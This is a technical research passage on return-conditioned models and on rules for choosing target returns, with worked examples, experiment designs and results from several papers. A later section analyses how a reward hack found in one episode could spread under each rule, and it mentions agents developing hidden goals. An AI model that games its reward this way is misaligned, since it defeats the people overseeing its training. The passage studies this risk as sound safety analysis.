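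The experimenter would train several copies of a language model on these records, each with a different set of background documents. One set would describe a gamble that usually loses but occasionally earns a huge score. Another would describe scoreboards that sometimes fail and show a random number from 0 to 200. A third would describe computer players who score very highly and always open in the left-hand corner, although this doesn't affect the score. No document would contain game records or instructions for playing to a particular score.

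The user would then request scores from 50 to 130. A model that infers causes should gamble, play normally or open in the corner, depending on the documents it was given. A model that extends a trend should play better as the requested score rises, regardless of the documents.

A model might still pass this test by linking the phrase "high score" with whatever its documents discuss. To check, the experimenter could change only how often the scoreboards fail. Given a request for 108 points, a failure is about 25 times as likely as honest play if scoreboards fail once in 100,000 games, but honest play is about 40 times as likely as a failure if they fail once in 100 million. A set of 10,000 records would probably contain no failures in either case, so the records could be identical.

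| Change | Undetermined | Trend | Inferred cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the request from 89 to 130 | No consistent direction | True score rises | Signs of the documented cause appear |
| Swap the background documents | No consistent effect | No effect | Style of play changes to match |
| Make scoreboard failures 1,000 times rarer | No consistent effect | No effect | Return to ordinary play moves from about 102 to 114 |
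| Write the score in words, or change the network | Large effect | Little effect | Little effect |

The experimenter would have to keep the temperature fixed. Each version would also need several training runs, because differences between runs are evidence for the undetermined view. The experimenter should also ask each model how often scoreboards fail. If a model answers correctly but plays the same way at both failure rates, it has learned about the cause but doesn't use what it learned when it plays.

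A separate measure could show whether the model believes the record. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asks a model whether a named thing is real or fictional, begins the answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Asking the same question about a game with 108 points would show whether doubt about the record rises along with the change in play. Repeating the tests on the post-trained model, with the score given once as a heading and once as an instruction, would show how much the results depend on how the assistant interprets the request.

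The experiment could be run on real text with a model whose training data end at a known date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes such a model and tests it on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The model's surprisal for events begins to rise around the end of its training data. An experimenter could give it a newspaper report of a non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 16 hours, which two British airmen achieved in 1919. If the report were dated 1890, the most likely explanation would be a hoax or a novel, but if it were dated 1930, a model that had read about the rapid progress of early aircraft could reasonably treat the flight as genuine. If the model inferred causes, its continuation should change with the date, from exposing the hoax or telling an adventure story to describing the engines and fuel.

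## How high to set the target

Anyone who runs a return-conditioned model has to choose a target, without knowing whether the model will extrapolate, infer a cause or do neither. The common rules for choosing give very different targets from the same data. In the game whose 10,000 recorded scores follow a bell curve with mean 50, standard deviation 10 and a best score of 89, a user who would like 150 points could end up requesting anything from 60 to 100:

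| Rule | Target | In this game | Can it exceed the best record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the request at the observed maximum | $\min(R, R_{\max})$ | 89 | No |
| Take a high percentile of the recorded returns | $F^{-1}(0.95)$ | 66 | No |
| Predict the best return available from the present state | an expectile with setting $m$ | 67 if $m=0.99$, 74 if $m=0.999$ | Not if the prediction is accurate |
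| Weight returns by the exponential of reward | a draw in proportion to $p(R)\,e^{R/\beta}$ | about 60 if $\beta=10$, about 100 if $\beta=2$ | Yes |

Here $F$ is the share of recorded scores at or below a given score, $p(R)$ is the model's estimate of the probability of return $R$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the user chooses. Multiplying a bell curve by $e^{R/\beta}$ moves its centre up by the variance divided by $\beta$, which is how the last rule reaches 100. The target can go above 89 because a network that estimates probabilities usually gives every score a nonzero probability, whereas probabilities taken directly from the records would be zero above 89.

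### Clipping and percentiles

The simplest rule is to clip the target at the highest return in the data, but that return comes from a single episode and may be inflated by luck or by exploiting flaws in the reward. The clipped target can also be too high for a particular network, as Nguyen and colleagues found with RvS.

A percentile depends much less on any single record. It also approximates a quantilizer. If the trusted source produces an output $x$ with probability $p(x)$, a quantilizer that picks from the best share $q$ produces it with probability

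$$p_q(x)=\begin{cases}p(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is among the best share } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $q=0.05$, no output becomes more than 20 times as likely as before.

The match is only approximate because requesting exactly 66 points is narrower than requesting 66 or more. About 1.1% of the scores in this game are exactly 66, so some actions could become up to 90 times as likely. The limit applies to each episode as a whole. If a program instead picks from the best tenth of actions at each of three steps, a sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely.

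Setting the target at a percentile of the recorded scores does not remove luck either. In the three-round game with a safe 10 points or a gamble for 100, the 90th percentile is 30, which is also the best target, but the 95th percentile is 110. Scoring 110 takes one winning gamble, one losing gamble and one safe round. Two gambles and one safe round average 20 points, less than the recorded players' average of 22.5.

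### Predicting the best return from the present state

Even the highest return in the training data may have no example from a given starting point. *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small maze. One recorded episode begins at the start, passes a crossing and misses the goal, for a return of 0. Another begins elsewhere, passes the same crossing and reaches the goal, for a return of 1. An agent at the start with a target of 1 has no example to follow and may walk into a bomb. With a target of 0, it reaches the crossing safely but then follows the first episode and misses the goal. The right target is 0 at the start and 1 from the crossing onwards, and subtracting rewards from the target as they arrive can't produce that change.

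Their network therefore predicts a new target at every step from the current state and recent history, then chooses an action to go with it. Liu and colleagues look up the best recorded return-to-go from each state, whereas this network learns to estimate it. For a recorded return-to-go $g$ and a prediction $\hat g$, it minimises the expectile loss

$$\mathcal L_m=\mathbb E\bigl[w\,(g-\hat g)^2\bigr],\qquad w=\begin{cases}m & \text{if } g\ge\hat g,\\ 1-m & \text{if } g<\hat g.\end{cases}$$

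At $m=0.5$ this is ordinary averaging. A higher $m$ penalizes predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high. Suppose 90% of the episodes passing through a state went on to earn nothing and 10% earned 100 points. The best prediction is 10 at $m=0.5$, 50 at $m=0.9$, 92 at $m=0.99$ and 99 at $m=0.999$.

Zhuang and colleagues prove that the ideal prediction approaches the highest recorded return as $m$ approaches 1 and never exceeds it. If the prediction were above every recorded return, all the errors would have the same weight, $1-m$, and lowering the prediction would shrink them all. The proof doesn't cover states that are missing from the data, where the network has to extrapolate. Setting $m=0.999$ led to overestimates on one robot dataset but didn't hurt performance. Performance did fall on some maze tasks, which Zhuang and colleagues suggest may come from overfitting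 to a few very large returns.

With the same training loss for both, the predicted target did 19% better than the observed maximum on two AntMaze datasets that contain complete routes from start to goal. It did 70% better on two that contain no complete route, where the agent has to stitch partial routes together. This is good evidence against using one fixed maximum for every state, but the scores being improved on were low. On the two stitching datasets, the method scored 13.2 and 10.6, compared with less than 1 for the Decision Transformer and about 80 for a form of Q-learning. On the nine robot datasets used in earlier comparisons, where stitching matters less, it scored a total of 708, compared with 673 for the Decision Transformer.

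Like a percentile, the prediction doesn't separate luck from skill.

### Exponential weighting on 41 games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, needed a rule that worked without a person choosing a target for each game. They trained one network with 200 million parameters to play 41 Atari games from recordings of agents at every stage of learning. The network predicts returns as well as actions. At each step the program draws a target with log-probability

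$$\log P(R\mid\text{history})+\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}$$

up to a constant, then draws an action to go with it. Lee and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10 and used one range of returns, from −20 to 100, for all the games. That is the exponential rule with $\beta=12$. Each extra point makes a return about 9% more likely to become the target, and an extra 60 points make it 148 times as likely.

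Lee and colleagues call the resulting targets "high-but-plausible". The network averaged 126% of human performance over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for its training data, and it outscored plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. In a number of games, its three best attempts also beat the best recorded score. Better consistency could have the same effect, and Lee and colleagues didn't report which targets preceded those attempts, so the scores don't show extrapolation from a high target.

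Some of the targets were probably not plausible at all. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) found that in two games the rule could select returns of 60 to 100, although no recorded episode of either game had earned that much. The shared scale may be part of the reason. A return of 80 is ordinary in some games, so the network may give it a small probability in others, which the exponential then multiplies.

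Tatematsu and Wachi kept the trained network and changed only the targets. In place of the exponential, they used the share of recorded episodes at each return that came from the last tenth of an agent's training:

$$P(\text{expert}\mid R)\;\propto\;\frac{\text{expert episodes with return }R}{\text{all episodes with return }R}.$$

They also corrected the network's predicted returns where these differed from the recorded frequencies. Across 39 games, performance rose from 135% to 173% of the human level. The new weighting accounted for most of the gain, reaching 161% by itself, while the correction alone reached 137%.

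This is the most direct evidence for keeping targets within each game's data, because the network's weights were identical throughout. It isn't conclusive, since the new rule also changes the choice among returns that do occur in the data. Performance improved by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four, including Frostbite, where it dropped from 50% of the human level to 19%.

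### Acting, relabelling and trying again

The other way to reach a high target is in steps, using the loop from the original upside-down method. The user raises the target as results improve, so each target stays close to results already achieved.

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, applied the loop to a Decision Transformer that had first learned from a fixed dataset. Training continues on a store of episodes, which starts with the highest-return ones from that dataset. After each new attempt, the program adds the episode, labeled with the return it actually achieved, and discards the oldest one. The network outputs a range of actions instead of a single action, and a lower limit on how much they vary keeps the agent trying new actions.

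After 200,000 more steps of experience, the average score over eight robot datasets rose from 69.4 to 75.6. Most of the gain came from one hopper dataset, where the score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. Halfcheetah scores hardly changed. On the simpler of two AntMaze datasets, the score rose from 53 to 89.

In these experiments, Zheng and colleagues fixed the target at twice an expert's return, far above anything the agent ever earned, rather than raising it as results improved. They also tried much larger targets and a schedule based on percentiles of the best returns so far, and both did worse. An impossible target can evidently be useful for collecting new episodes, because each episode that falls short is relabelled with the return it actually earned. This does not show that the network learned what twice an expert's return involves, since no episode ever carried that label.

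By the end of the loop, the choice of target had little effect on how well the agent performed. Before the extra training, the hopper's return rose with the target until it levelled off at around 0.85 on the scale used by Zheng and colleagues. Afterwards it levelled off at around 0.1, and very high targets made it slightly lower and more variable. Zheng's team suggests that the network had concentrated on a single policy.

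### Marks's case for a percentile

Sam Marks's *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022) treats the rule for choosing targets as a safety question too. Marks starts with a model trained only on human behaviour. Such a model does nothing dangerous during training, because it learns from recordings. It also learns values that the score leaves out, such as not knocking over vases.

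He expects this model to stay near the level of the best people, which is also roughly where Hubinger and colleagues would stop. To go further, he proposes the loop of acting and retraining, with a target that rises as returns improve. He prefers to set the target at a percentile of the returns so far, such as the 95th. New behaviour should then spread slowly and tentatively, giving people time to notice a bad strategy and lower its score. He also suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human records.

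Exponential weighting makes him more nervous, because a very high reward can make an action likely even if people almost never take it. In the appendix mentioned earlier, he proves that the rule is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\pi$ as the original model's distribution over whole episodes $x$ and $\pi'$ as the new one, such training maximises

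$$J(\pi')=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi'}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi'$ has moved from $\pi$. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Now let $\pi^*(x)=\pi(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting gives

$$J(\pi')=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

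which is highest when $\pi'=\pi^*$. A return-conditioned model can sample from $\pi^*$ in two steps, by drawing a return in proportion to $p(R)e^{R/\beta}$ and then generating an episode conditioned on it. The probability of an episode with return $R$ is then $p(R)e^{R/\beta}/Z$ times $\pi(x)/p(R)$, which is $\pi^*(x)$.

The proof assumes that the model chooses everything in the episode. That is true when it writes a text, but a player doesn't choose how the dice fall, and one commenter warned that the rule therefore causes an optimism bias. In the three-round game with $\beta=10$, drawing targets by exponential weight favours the gamble on the first move by about 400 to 1, whereas an agent that maximised reward with the same penalty would favour the safe action by 1.6 to 1.

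Marks gives several caveats. The method needs tasks that people can already perform safely, even if badly, which may rule out managing a power grid. A network that imitates people closely will explore little, and loosening the imitation will lead it to try more new things, both good and bad. The network might imitate people by some unfamiliar internal method, so that a small change in it produces behaviour people would not expect. Nothing in the scheme prevents a network from developing hidden goals during training.

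### One reward hack in 10,000 episodes

The comments on Marks's post contain a dispute about how quickly a bad strategy would spread. Marks imagines an agent with a memory of 10,000 episodes and a target in the top 5% of their returns. By chance, one episode finds a reward hack that scores far above the rest. The top 5% contains 500 episodes, and 499 of them are honest. If the model gives the hack probability $h$ under this condition, its training error on those episodes is

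$$-\log h-499\log(1-h),$$

which is lowest at $h=1/500$. A model that always hacked would predict the other 499 episodes terribly. Marks concludes that the agent should hack slightly more often than before, without suddenly switching.

One commenter objected that a capable model learns how its environment works, so a single example could be enough to change its strategy. The model would also revise what it considers a high score. If scores seemed to follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and then one episode scored 10,000, the bell curve would have to be wrong, and the model's best estimate of the 95th percentile might move most of the way to 10,000. An agent might even hack to hit a modest target exactly, because the hack gives it more control over the final score. The commenter added that an argument that a model will only probably behave safely provides little assurance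 of safety.

Marks replied that this misdescribes the method, because the network learns to imitate past episodes that earned a given return, not to find the surest way to earn it. He added that a separate program calculates the percentile from the stored episodes, so one outlier hardly moves it. He is right about the percentile. But his argument about imitation holds only if the network matches the recorded frequencies, and the objection is that a large network may instead generalise from one striking example.

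Even on Marks's own assumptions, the slow phase is short. If the agent generates 10,000 new episodes at the learned rate of 1 in 500, about 20 will be hacks. Those 20 make up 4% of the next top 500, so the following 10,000 episodes contain about 400, and the rate after that is 80%. The number of hacks grows twentyfold each round until most episodes are hacks. Keeping half the data human still leaves tenfold growth. People would have about 20 chances to catch the hack in the first round, so the scheme depends on their recognising it.

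The other rules would spread the hack faster. If every episode without the hack scored 100 points and the hack scored 10,000, clipping at the observed maximum would make the hack's score the target at once. Exponential weighting would choose that score about two times in three, even with $\beta$ as high as 1,000. An expectile with $m=0.99$ would set the target at 197, which is below the maximum but is a score no episode ever earned. But requesting exactly the 95th-percentile score would leave the hack out at first, as long as the network didn't use it to reach that score.

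### Outcome labels in current models

Recent robot models mostly don't use numerical targets. These vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and their training data mix good and bad attempts. *π*0.6* (2025) describes one that receives a yes-or-no label based on each action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than what the robot would normally do in that state. According to *ALIGN* (2026), another model, χ0, also produces a yes-or-no label by comparing predicted advantages with a threshold.

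Conditioning a robot on the label "positive" never goes beyond the training data, because many recorded actions carry that label. Russo's guarantee for success conditioning also applies only when the condition sometimes occurs. The threshold for a positive label, rather than the target, now determines how much is demanded of the robot. A higher threshold leaves fewer but better examples and moves the robot further from plain imitation. *π*0.6* describes its threshold as a trade-off of this kind.

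Earlier work had fixed the threshold at zero and instead strengthened the label's effect when the robot ran, a technique known as classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, it chooses actions according to

$$\hat\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid\text{positive})}{\pi(a)}\right)^{w}.$$

Setting $w=1$ gives ordinary conditioning. If a robot has two possible actions and takes one of them 50% of the time in general and 60% of the time under the positive label, then $w=3$ raises that action's share to 77%. By Bayes' rule, this is like conditioning on three independent positive labels for the same action, a combination that no record contains. A model with only two labels can therefore still extend a trend past its data. The 2025 model's developers found it easier to get good results by adjusting the threshold than by adjusting $w$.

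*π0.7* (2026) uses richer labels, which can include each training episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a marker for any segment where the robot made a mistake. These labels let the developers train on failures and on recordings of earlier models without teaching the robot to fail. At run time, the prompt specifies high speed, high quality and no mistakes. The quality scale stops at 5, but the prompt could still combine an unusually high speed with perfect quality in a way that no recorded episode does.

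Some language-model experiments deliberately set targets outside the training range. Harris and colleagues, for example, described an evaluator less suggestible than any in training. Other work has no explicit target. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) approximates the reward-weighted distribution from Marks's proof by sampling instead of retraining the model. In this approach, $\beta$ determines how extreme the implicit target is. If the reward scores of a model's texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, even far from the average, $\beta=0.2$ raises the average score by five standard deviations, a level the original model would reach about once in 3.5 million texts.
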